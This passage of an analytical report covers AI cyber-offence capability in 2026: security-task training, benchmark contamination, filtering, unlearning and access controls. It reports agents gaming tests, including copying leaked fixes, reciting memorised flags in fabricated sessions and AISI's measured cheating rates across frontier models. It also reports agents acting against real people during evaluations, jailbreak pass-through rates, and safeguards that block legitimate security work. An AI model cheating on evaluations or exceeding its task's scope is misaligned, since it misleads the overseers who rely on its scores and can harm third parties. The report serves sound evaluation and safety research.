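All eight remaining failures involved the one kind of weakness that the researchers had deliberately withheld from training, on which the model succeeded in two of ten runs. It usually identified the weakness but couldn't complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a general model nearly eight times larger, succeeded in all ten runs without the special training. Normann and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned too little about this subject in pretraining. A single withheld weakness is limited evidence, but the result suggests that practice makes an agent reliable at what it practises and doesn't replace broad knowledge.

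Agents can also learn bad habits from practice. When the researchers added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the model began trying familiar attacks before looking at the machine. By the end of training, its success rate on new machines had fallen from a peak of 90 percent to 75 percent.

Generated challenges still draw on public security material, because someone has to know which weaknesses to plant. One of the ten generators uses programs from GTFOBins, a volunteer-maintained list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. A short entry in that list can become hundreds of exercises.

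*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) plants flaws in real open-source software. Some imitate old flaws from the CVE list and are planted in code that resembles the code where the old flaw occurred. An altered program must still pass all its normal tests, and an input must trigger the flaw in the altered version but not in the unaltered one. The method produced 1,034 flaws in 80 projects without relying on anyone to discover new ones.

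They fine-tuned models on successful attempts to patch the flaws. Training Gemma 4 31B on its own successes raised its score on 150 real flaws from 58.0 to 64.7 percent, a gain of ten patches. Since it had no stronger teacher, the model probably improved by doing more consistently what it could already do. The practice tasks had the same format as the test, which may also have helped. On flaws in other programming languages, its score rose only from 12.2 to 12.4 percent. Training Gemma on successes from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini raised its scores to 72.7 percent on the first test and 14.8 percent on the second.

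### Security practice in a leading model's training

Most of these experiments used small models and a single kind of task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes security practice as part of much broader training. Security made up 4 percent of the reinforcement learning tasks, while coding made up 68 percent.

For the security tasks, the agent receives a real program and a description of a known flaw, and has to construct an input that triggers the flaw. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a public service that tests open-source software with malformed inputs and has accumulated tens of thousands of confirmed flaws. A complex program can crash in many ways, so the checker accepts an input only if it causes the right type of crash in the right place. The tasks draw on the public record of the flaw, the program and the original crash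 report, and don't need a writeup.

Public fixes can spoil this kind of training. In the coding tasks, agents sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software and copied the fix from it. Xiaomi's researchers cut off network access and used another agent to search the practice environments for leaked answers. It found many leaks the researchers had missed. In the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts.

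### Is cyber ability a by-product?

Anthropic and AISI have both suggested that models' recent gains in cyber ability are largely a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, models would improve at hacking even without training on security challenges, and the methods of CTF-Dojo and its successors would matter mainly for small specialised models.

Some of the evidence fits this well. AISI estimates similar doubling times for security tasks (4.7 months) and METR's software tasks (4.2 months). General models can also do well at a specialist model's task without training on the generated machines. In Normann and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 runs, compared with 93.3 percent for the specially trained model, though Gemma 4 31B succeeded in only 80.8 percent.

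But neither model is known to be free of security training. Xiaomi disclosed its 4 percent, but another developer could include as much without outsiders knowing. The strong results of general models therefore show that an agent doesn't need these particular exercises, but it may still need other security training.

The failure of the software-engineering models is fairly weak evidence against the claim, because those were small models that had overlearned one kind of task, and the claim is about broad improvement in much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 is a better counterexample, since it captured fewer flags on ExploitGym than the older Opus 4.6. But that was partly because it gave up early, which reflects habit as much as skill.

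The scores in *MiMo-V2.6* allow a more detailed comparison. The model comes in two versions, of which Pro is the larger.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 1.5 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| CyberGym (triggering a known flaw) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | not given |
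| ExploitGym (exploiting a known flaw) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench (stages of an exploit) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |

Coding and security performance rose together from one model generation to the next, as the by-product claim predicts. But the training also included security practice, so the rise can't show whether the security gains came from better coding or from that practice. CyberGym is the least informative test of this because its task is almost the same as the one the models practised. Xiaomi also corrected faults in CyberGym.

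The differences between models of the same generation are harder to explain by coding ability alone. Flash and Pro score almost the same on long software tasks and on triggering flaws, yet Pro scores three times as high on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol is barely ahead of Pro on software but far ahead on both exploit tests. Writing an exploit evidently requires something that these coding scores don't measure. It could be knowledge of exploitation techniques, which a larger model can retain more of, or skill from more security practice in OpenAI's training. It could also be persistence on very hard problems, which would be a general improvement and not one specific to security.

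The by-product claim therefore plausibly explains much of the recent progress, but it is too simple an account of exploit writing. It also concerns only which part of training produced the improvement. Cyber ability could be a by-product of general training and still depend heavily on what security researchers have published. A model that becomes better at reasoning can make better use of everything it has read, including the security text in its pretraining data. Normann and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning tends to strengthen behaviour that a model already has after pretraining.

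A developer could test the claim directly by running reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with the security tasks and once with extra coding tasks in their place. If both versions did equally well on ExploitGym, the security tasks would have helped no more than the extra coding tasks did.

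## Whether a high score shows skill or knowledge of published answers

A test that checks only the flag gives the same score to an agent that broke into the program and one that already knew the answer. Many old challenges and their writeups are online, so the second case is a real possibility.

### How a published answer raises a score

Suppose an organiser turns MeterDesk into a CTF challenge, with the flag on another customer's bill, and players then publish writeups. A model trained on those writeups may remember the flag, or it may remember only the method and go straight to the account number in the web address. An agent with internet access may also find a writeup during the test.

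A tester can rule out remembered flags by generating a new flag for every run. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, reports that some models made up an entire session, including the computer's replies, and ended it with a flag they had memorised in training. A new flag would expose this because the memorised one would not match.

Changing the flag does not prevent a model from using a method it remembers. To guard against this, the tester can alter the challenge so that the published solution fails, for example by moving MeterDesk's missing check to a different page. If the score then drops sharply, the model was probably relying on the old solution, unless the change also made the challenge harder. The tester can also use only challenges that are newer than the model's training data, but must replace them for each new generation of models.

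A tester can block internet access to prevent lookups, or read the logs afterwards to detect them. *CTFusion* reports that an agent's success rate on 180 old challenges rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent when it was given web search. The paper identified 63 cases in the logs where the agent copied a flag from a public source and eight where it used a writeup. The percentages fit 68 and 130 solutions out of 540 (three models on 180 challenges), so copied flags could account for the entire gain of 62. But blocking the internet also removes a normal part of the work, because human players search the web all the time.

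Remembering a method can be a real skill. A tester who sees a number in a web address and tries the next one is using experience, and so is a model that learned the same habit from hundreds of writeups. A high score is misleading when the model's knowledge applies only to the challenge in the test.

### What the records of runs show

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined records of agents' attempts to find out how often they got flags by genuinely solving the challenges. Six models from 2026 made 1,435 attempts at 240 public challenges and obtained 1,056 flags. Two language models checked where each flag first appeared and whether an attack came before it. Security researchers who reviewed a sample agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that a solution was genuine.

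| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| By carrying out an attack | 72.9% |
| By working out the answer in its reasoning, as a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| With no evidence of either | 16.2% |

In 151 cases in the last group, the agent could read the flag without attacking anything. Only 17 cases, or 1.6 percent of all flags, involved memory or a lookup. Badly built challenges therefore inflated these scores much more than published answers did. When the researchers counted only flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 percentage points. That standard is too strict for some challenges, since an agent can legitimately solve a cipher puzzle by reasoning alone.

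The 1.6 percent doesn't include runs in which a model remembered how to solve the challenge. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag. Recall of a flag is easy to see in the record, but if the model had remembered the solution and carried it out, the run would have looked like a genuine attack.

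Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and tested whether the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Nobody had published the answers, but a model that has memorized the original program can detect what has changed. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and *CyberForge* also planted flaws in open-source software, so their results may have the same weakness. Memorized code helps much less with a flaw that has been in a program for years, because the memorized version contains it too.

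Telling a model not to use its memory doesn't reliably work. In a separate test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did so. *CTFusion* tried a similar instruction on two older models, and their solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The drop is consistent with memory having helped, but it is only about one and a half standard errors, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

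### OpenAI's check on ExploitBench

The most informative check on a leading model's score comes from OpenAI, which doubted its own result on ExploitBench. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch. A program then checks which of 16 stages the agent reached, from triggering the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. In the main test in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in September.

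OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have "artificially inflated" this score, and gives an example. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given. It then recalled a different published flaw, unpatched in that old version of V8, and used it to run its own code. Turning that memory into a working exploit took skill, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

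Lee and Brumley took precautions against copied answers. Their grader runs each exploit several times and rearranges the program's memory between runs, so an exploit with memory addresses copied from a writeup fails. None of the 429 submissions they found with fixed addresses earned credit. A remembered exploit that computes the addresses could still pass. Lee and Brumley saw agents recall techniques rather than whole exploits, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

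OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports much lower scores on the company's second test, which used the 20 V8 flaws disclosed in summer 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

| Model | 41 older flaws | 20 newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5 percent to the test's limit of 300 turns and says the model reached 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits.

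Memory is an obvious explanation for Astra's 61-point drop, but the scoring also changed. On the older flaws, OpenAI counted the best result from five attempts and gave credit for partial progress. Partial credit can't explain a perfect score, which requires running attacker-chosen code on every flaw at least once. The five attempts could explain a good deal. On the newer test, OpenAI appears to have averaged over attempts, because counting each of 20 flaws once as solved or unsolved would give a multiple of 5 percent, and none of the three scores is one. If 39 percent is the success rate of a single attempt, and is the same for every flaw, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

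1 − (1 − 0.39)^5 ≈ 0.92

or 92 percent. If Astra instead always succeeds on some flaws and never on the others, five attempts are no better than one and the figure stays at 39 percent. The change in counting could therefore explain most of the drop or none of it. Results for each flaw would settle this, but OpenAI gives only the averages.

The newer tasks may also be harder. They include official releases of Chrome, whereas the older test uses V8 outside the full browser. OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. The newer test also requires the agent to exploit the specified flaw, so switching to a remembered one, as Astra did in the older test, shouldn't count.

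To separate these explanations, OpenAI could first score both sets in the same way. It could then compare Astra with a model that had seen neither set in training. If each score is a percentage, a rough estimate of the effect of memory is

(Astra's older score − Astra's newer score) − (other model's older score − other model's newer score)

Suppose Astra's score fell from 90 percent on the first set to 40 percent on the second, while a model trained before either set was published fell from 60 to 30. The older model's 30-point drop would reflect the harder tasks, and the remaining 20 points of Astra's drop would reflect memory. But a model that old would probably fail nearly every task in both sets. A more practical test is to wait for a model whose training data includes the summer 2026 flaws, then test it on those flaws and on a new set that experts judge equally difficult. A much higher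 score on the summer flaws would suggest that the model was relying on memory.

Astra is clearly skilled at exploitation, though it is unclear how much its perfect score overstates that skill. It scored 39 percent, more than three times Sol's better score, on flaws that neither model is likely to have read about. It also used two zero-days during the test, which no published answer could have supplied.

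Which score matters more depends on the target. The newer test is a better guide to what Astra could do with a flaw announced this week. But a company that still runs a browser from 2024 is in as much danger from a remembered exploit as from a newly invented one.

### Tasks that nobody has published

Testers can avoid published answers by using private tasks. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI also used to test Astra, consists of 262 compiled programs derived from 19 privately developed ones. The agent has to work out what they do without the source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four, compared with 55.9 and 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorised answers can't explain these scores if the programs have stayed private. But the tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because each original program supplied about 14 of them.

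Scores are lower when the agent has to find unknown flaws. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, 21 of which involve a zero-day. Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 and Sol on one. Irregular's FrontierCyber has no published answers either, and Astra solved 38 percent of it. These tests differ too much in difficulty for their scores to measure the effect of memory, but they show that Astra can succeed without a published answer to remember.

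OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system are further evidence of this. According to the system card, experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could read about known techniques on the web. It took 29 hours to produce a working browser exploit, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. AISI's Zero Energy range was also new, so it had no published writeups when Astra took it over.

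Other models do much worse on a private test from a small website. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* describes 100 practice systems, most of which resemble websites such as MeterDesk. Agents attack them without source code or hints. To solve a system, an agent has to prove four successive steps, and it gets a second try if it fails. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 systems solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. Opus 5 completed 178 of the 400 steps, so it often got partway through systems it didn't solve.

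The low scores don't measure the best AI can do. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 is among the 20 ranked entries, and the site left out 11 others because they refused too many tasks. Most of the leading entries averaged about 25 minutes per system, which suggests a time limit far below the hours Astra had for its browser exploit. BB Arena also sells practice systems for AI training, so it has a commercial interest in the value of private tasks. Outsiders have to trust it to keep its test systems out of what it sells. Even if it keeps them separate, a score of 22 can't show that memory of published answers inflates scores elsewhere unless it is compared with a score on published tasks of equal difficulty.

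### Live competitions

A live CTF has new challenges, no writeups and human teams working on the same problems. *CTFusion* entered agents in five live competitions in 2025. They solved 6.3 percent of the live challenges and 14.4 percent of the old university-level ones. Memory of published answers may explain part of that difference, but the two groups were only roughly matched in difficulty. All the models were also weak by 2026 standards, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

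These agents have no individual placings against human teams because the researchers ran them all through one team account and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. This kept AI entries from filling the scoreboard, which was fairer to the human competitors, but it made the test less useful for comparing an agent with them.

The 2026 results from Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions, include a comparison between human teams and teams using AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams using AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them. This is evidence that the best people could still compete in August 2026, at least on these challenges. It is weaker evidence about what an agent can do alone, because "AI-augmented" teams combine an agent's work with their members'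 own skill.

Such comparisons may soon become uninformative, for the reason OtterSec gave. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that typical solving times are falling and more teams are completing every challenge.

Some organisers have responded by creating separate events for AI. *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 千龙网, describes an August 2026 competition in Hong Kong that drew 290 teams. The 40 finalists built their own agents and deployed them in a simulated network. Separate events keep agents off the scoreboards of human competitions, but their rankings compare agents only with one another.

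### Breaking the rules of a test

An agent can also get an answer by breaking the rules, even when nobody has published a solution. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined had sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests without being prompted to. AISI counted actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

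| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates are lower bounds because the language model AISI used to find cheating attempts may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. AISI thinks the differences depend largely on how developers trained the models.

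Suppose a model captures the flag in 70 percent of its runs and tries to cheat in 12.6 percent. Its score without cheating would be between 57.4 percent, if every run with an attempt succeeded only because of cheating, and 70 percent, if the attempts made no difference. Cheating can also change a ranking. The rates of attempted cheating for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differ by 3.6 points, more than the 2.8 points between their scores on AISI's expert tier.

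AISI says it reviews the transcripts behind its published scores by hand and knows of no successful cheating in them. So those scores are probably not inflated by the full amount, but a tester who only counted flags could not be confident of that. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking a model about its cheating is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. The models' answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes as permitted. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the cheating in 87 percent of cases.

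Astra may be less prone to this. OpenAI tested it on difficult or impossible tasks that offered a chance to go beyond the authorised target. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI designed this test in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, so it is better evidence about that kind of behaviour than about cheating in general.

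Rule-breaking can affect people outside the test as well as the score. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in July in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges, none successful. Testing offline would have prevented these actions and any lookup of published answers, but AISI gives agents internet access because a real attacker's agent would have it.

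## What AI developers can withhold: training data, learned skill and access

If a model can take over a simulated company network in an AISI test, a criminal could use it to take over a real one. The developer can try to prevent this by keeping security text out of the training data, removing skill the model has already learned, or limiting who can use the model and for what.

### Filtering training data

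Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers need a program to pick out the unwanted ones. They can train a small model, called a classifier, on examples of text to keep and text to remove. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to be unwanted, and the developers remove every document above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text.

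O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data to remove biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Before using a classifier, they ran a word search, which takes little computation. It looked for terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had listed from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the collection, were kept without going to the classifier. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

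In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main collection. Much of that was probably ordinary biology. When they used the classifier on the text for a later stage of training, it cleared nearly half of the documents that the word search had caught.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered text. The unfiltered model answered about half of the four-option biology questions correctly, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent. The researchers therefore used stricter versions of the test, including one in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common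 sense and reading comprehension.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it on the missing material. When the researchers tried this, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after about 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after training could withstand. They concede that this is not much retraining in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker could continue for longer. The researchers expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text to train on, since the datasets and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

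Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. The models were also small and had not been trained to work as agents. The experiment shows that filtering can keep facts out of such a model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether filtering would stop a large agent from carrying out a task.

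### Would it work for security?

No published experiment seems to have filtered security text out of a model's pretraining data and then measured how well the model could hack. There are reasons to expect filtering to have a weaker effect in cybersecurity than in biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in only a small subset of a model's training documents. Some security knowledge fits this description, such as the known ways out of V8's sandbox, which are detailed techniques that few people write about. But to notice the missing check in MeterDesk, a model mainly needs to know how a web application should handle logins, which any good programming tutorial explains. A developer could remove every writeup about stolen bills, but removing the tutorials too would make the model a worse programmer. Filtering would therefore probably weaken exploit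 writing more than flaw finding. Normann and colleagues' small model is slight evidence for this, since it could usually spot an unpractised weakness but not exploit it.

The overlap also makes the sorting harder, because a programmer's note on a fix, such as "check the length before copying", is both ordinary programming advice and a description of a vulnerability. Open-source projects contain huge numbers of such notes.

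A filtered model could relearn a lot by practising on generated puzzles like those of Muzsai and colleagues. But a model learns from this practice only if it sometimes succeeds, so one trained on no security material would improve more slowly at first and might never make progress on the hardest tasks.

Text for retraining would also be easy to find. Yu and colleagues assembled 2.8 billion tokens of security text, about 9 times as much as the biology attack used, and Suryanto and colleagues assembled 11.8 billion, about 39 times as much. At the speed of that attack, training a model of the same size on the larger collection would take two graphics processors about four weeks. Security does not have the shortage of material that O'Brien and colleagues rely on, at least while researchers keep publishing.

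An agent with web access might not need retraining, because it could look up flaw descriptions like those that helped GPT-4 so much in Fang and colleagues' test. A filtered model would probably use them less effectively than GPT-4 did, but nobody has measured the difference.

Filtering would also hurt defenders, since a model with little knowledge of attacks reviews code poorly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could avoid this by letting trusted users' models consult a database of the material filtered out of the training data.

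Some leading developers say that they filter harmful text out of pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists classification among the company's data-cleaning methods, but this does not show whether the company removed any security text.

### Unlearning

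Filtering training data requires a developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove knowledge or a skill from a finished model. It typically uses a "forget" set of unwanted text and a "retain" set of text on which the model's performance should not drop.

O'Brien and colleagues used a method called circuit breaking as their comparison for filtering. When a model reads a passage, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. Let u be that list before unlearning and v the list afterwards. For passages in the retain set, training keeps v close to u. For passages in the forget set, it pushes the model towards

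u · v = 0

which means that the new activity points in a direction unrelated to the old one. The model then can't process the passage in the way it used to, although most of its parameters have barely changed.

WMDP, a benchmark from 2024, gave researchers a common way to measure unlearning. It has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If unlearning has worked, the model's score on the relevant questions falls towards the 25 percent that guessing would give, while its scores on unrelated tests stay the same. The cybersecurity questions are a limited measure of risk because they test what a model can recall, and a model that fails them could still find a flaw by reading code and running the program.

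O'Brien and colleagues later reported that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid existing unlearning methods. At the speed of their own attack, 300 steps would take half an hour. Circuit breaking quickly wore off even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. Unlearning probably works mostly by hiding what a model knows, since articles about other subjects could not restore knowledge that was gone.

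Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous biology information supplied in the prompt, while filtering the training data did not. Models with both protections resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone. But none of the defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

Unlearning is more useful for closed models, because customers can't change the parameters unless the developer lets them. But for security, the forget and retain sets would be hard to separate. If the forget set includes instructions for exploiting a missing length check and the retain set includes instructions for repairing one, training pushes the model in opposite directions on nearly the same subject.

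### The attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to make the model worse at hacking but not at other tasks. The announcement does not describe the method or include any measurement of its effect.

The test scores are roughly what a partial success would produce. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 percent on a coding test, up from 53.4 percent for Opus 4.6. The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes its cyber ability as similar to its predecessor's. On ExploitGym, it captured 9 flags, down from 36 for Opus 4.6. That drop is about four standard errors, too large to be chance. Counting only flags captured with the flaw each model was given, the drop was from 15 to 7, which is less than two standard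 errors and could be chance.

A low score can't show whether a model has lost a skill. Opus 4.7 tended to give up early on ExploitGym, possibly because of Anthropic's training, but a model that gives up early may still be able to write the exploit if a user tells it to keep going. Opus 4.7 also succeeded every time at Normann and colleagues' easier Linux task, so it retained some ability to attack computers.

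Anthropic could test whether its attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's security skill worked by training a second copy identically but without that attempt. If the second copy scored higher on security tests and the same on coding tests, the reduction worked. Anthropic could then give both copies the same short course of practice on security tasks. If the reduced copy caught up within a few hundred examples, the training had hidden the skill rather than removed it. Only Anthropic can run this experiment, and without it, the flat scores might just mean that this model improved unevenly.

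### Leaving out the practice

Anthropic then tried a simpler restriction. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. This limited practice at those tasks but not reading about them, since the training data for Opus 5 included public web pages. The system card compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, in tests run without safeguards.

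| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: caused at least a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: took full control, out of about 830 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Known Firefox flaws: working exploit, share of 250 attempts | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

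Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained either model on such tasks. This is the best evidence yet that cyber skill is largely a by-product of general improvement. It also means that a developer can't keep a model's cyber ability from increasing just by leaving cyber exercises out of its training.

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. This could be because exploitation is the part that needs special practice, but the two models may also differ in size and in the rest of their training, which could explain the gap.

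The restraint made little difference on AISI's ranges. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. It also reached step 22 of 23 on "Doing Life", a similar range with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No earlier model had got that far, though Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview completed more steps on average. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had got in.

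### Limiting who can use a model

Since models acquire the skill anyway, developers put most of their effort into controlling its use. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifiers on what users ask and what the model does, watch for suspicious accounts, and give vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions.

The strictest option is to withhold a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners of Project Glasswing, becoming the first AI company to restrict a new model that way because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic began selling a model of that class more widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but it routes risky requests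 to the weaker Opus 4.8. A small group of defenders and infrastructure companies can use Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted.

Anthropic's classifiers work in two stages, much like the biology filter. A low-compute detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it detects something suspicious, a separate language model decides whether to block the exchange. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

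| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, copying out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounty work, writing exploits | Block for ordinary users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
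| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, reading logs, studying malware | Allow |

The high-risk category includes much of the ordinary work of security professionals. A penetration tester and a criminal can type the same request, and the classifier has no way to detect the contract that authorises the tester's work. Anthropic says it will block requests in this category until it has better ways to recognise legitimate users.

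OpenAI also has several levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the company offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for authorised security work, only to vetted security companies and researchers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version had strong restrictions. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Astra exploit scores that OpenAI published just before the release are for Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can get from the model.

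### How well refusals hold

In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of harmful cyber requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. The share that got through fell by nearly four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 percent.

An attacker can try again, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight would get through is

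1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

or about 51 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol it would be over 98 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the next. The calculation also leaves out the other layers of protection. Classifiers may catch what the model lets through, and repeated attempts can draw attention to the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker also usually needs help with many steps, not just one answer.

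Anthropic's tests on Opus 5 included the classifiers. One outside firm spent about 100 hours trying to get the model to complete a set of harmful tasks and succeeded on one, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. A second firm spent 16 hours and a third ran an automated attacker 150 times per task, and neither succeeded. These are good results, but 100 hours is two and a half weeks of one person's work, and a criminal group or an intelligence agency could spend far longer.

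Access rules also don't cover what happens inside the company that develops the model. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but they didn't apply to the internal test that led to it. Developers need such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

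### The cost to legitimate researchers

Most people who ask a model about security are presumably not attackers, so even an accurate classifier will block more requests from other people than from attackers. Suppose that 1 in 100 security requests comes from an attacker, and that a classifier blocks 95 percent of attackers' requests and 5 percent of all others. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block 95 from attackers and 495 from everyone else.

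Anthropic deliberately accepts that its safeguards will block some legitimate requests. It gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends. They can slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when software uses the model directly, the task stops.

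Too much caution can make everyone less safe by stopping defenders from finding flaws. Anthropic relaxed some restrictions with Opus 5, which lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities. It expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 still blocks searches of compiled programs, on the theory that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. That theory is reasonable for a company checking its own product, but it works less well for open-source software, where attackers also have the source code, or for a researcher testing a router whose maker doesn't publish its code.

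Researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for exemptions from the blocks on bug bounty work and vulnerability research, and enterprise customers can also request an exemption for penetration testing. A freelance tester may find it harder to qualify than a large security company that does the same work. Vetting can also fail to prevent misuse, because an approved company may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

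### A few months behind

These measures protect only the models of developers who choose to use them, and some competitors publish their models' parameters. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. For models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

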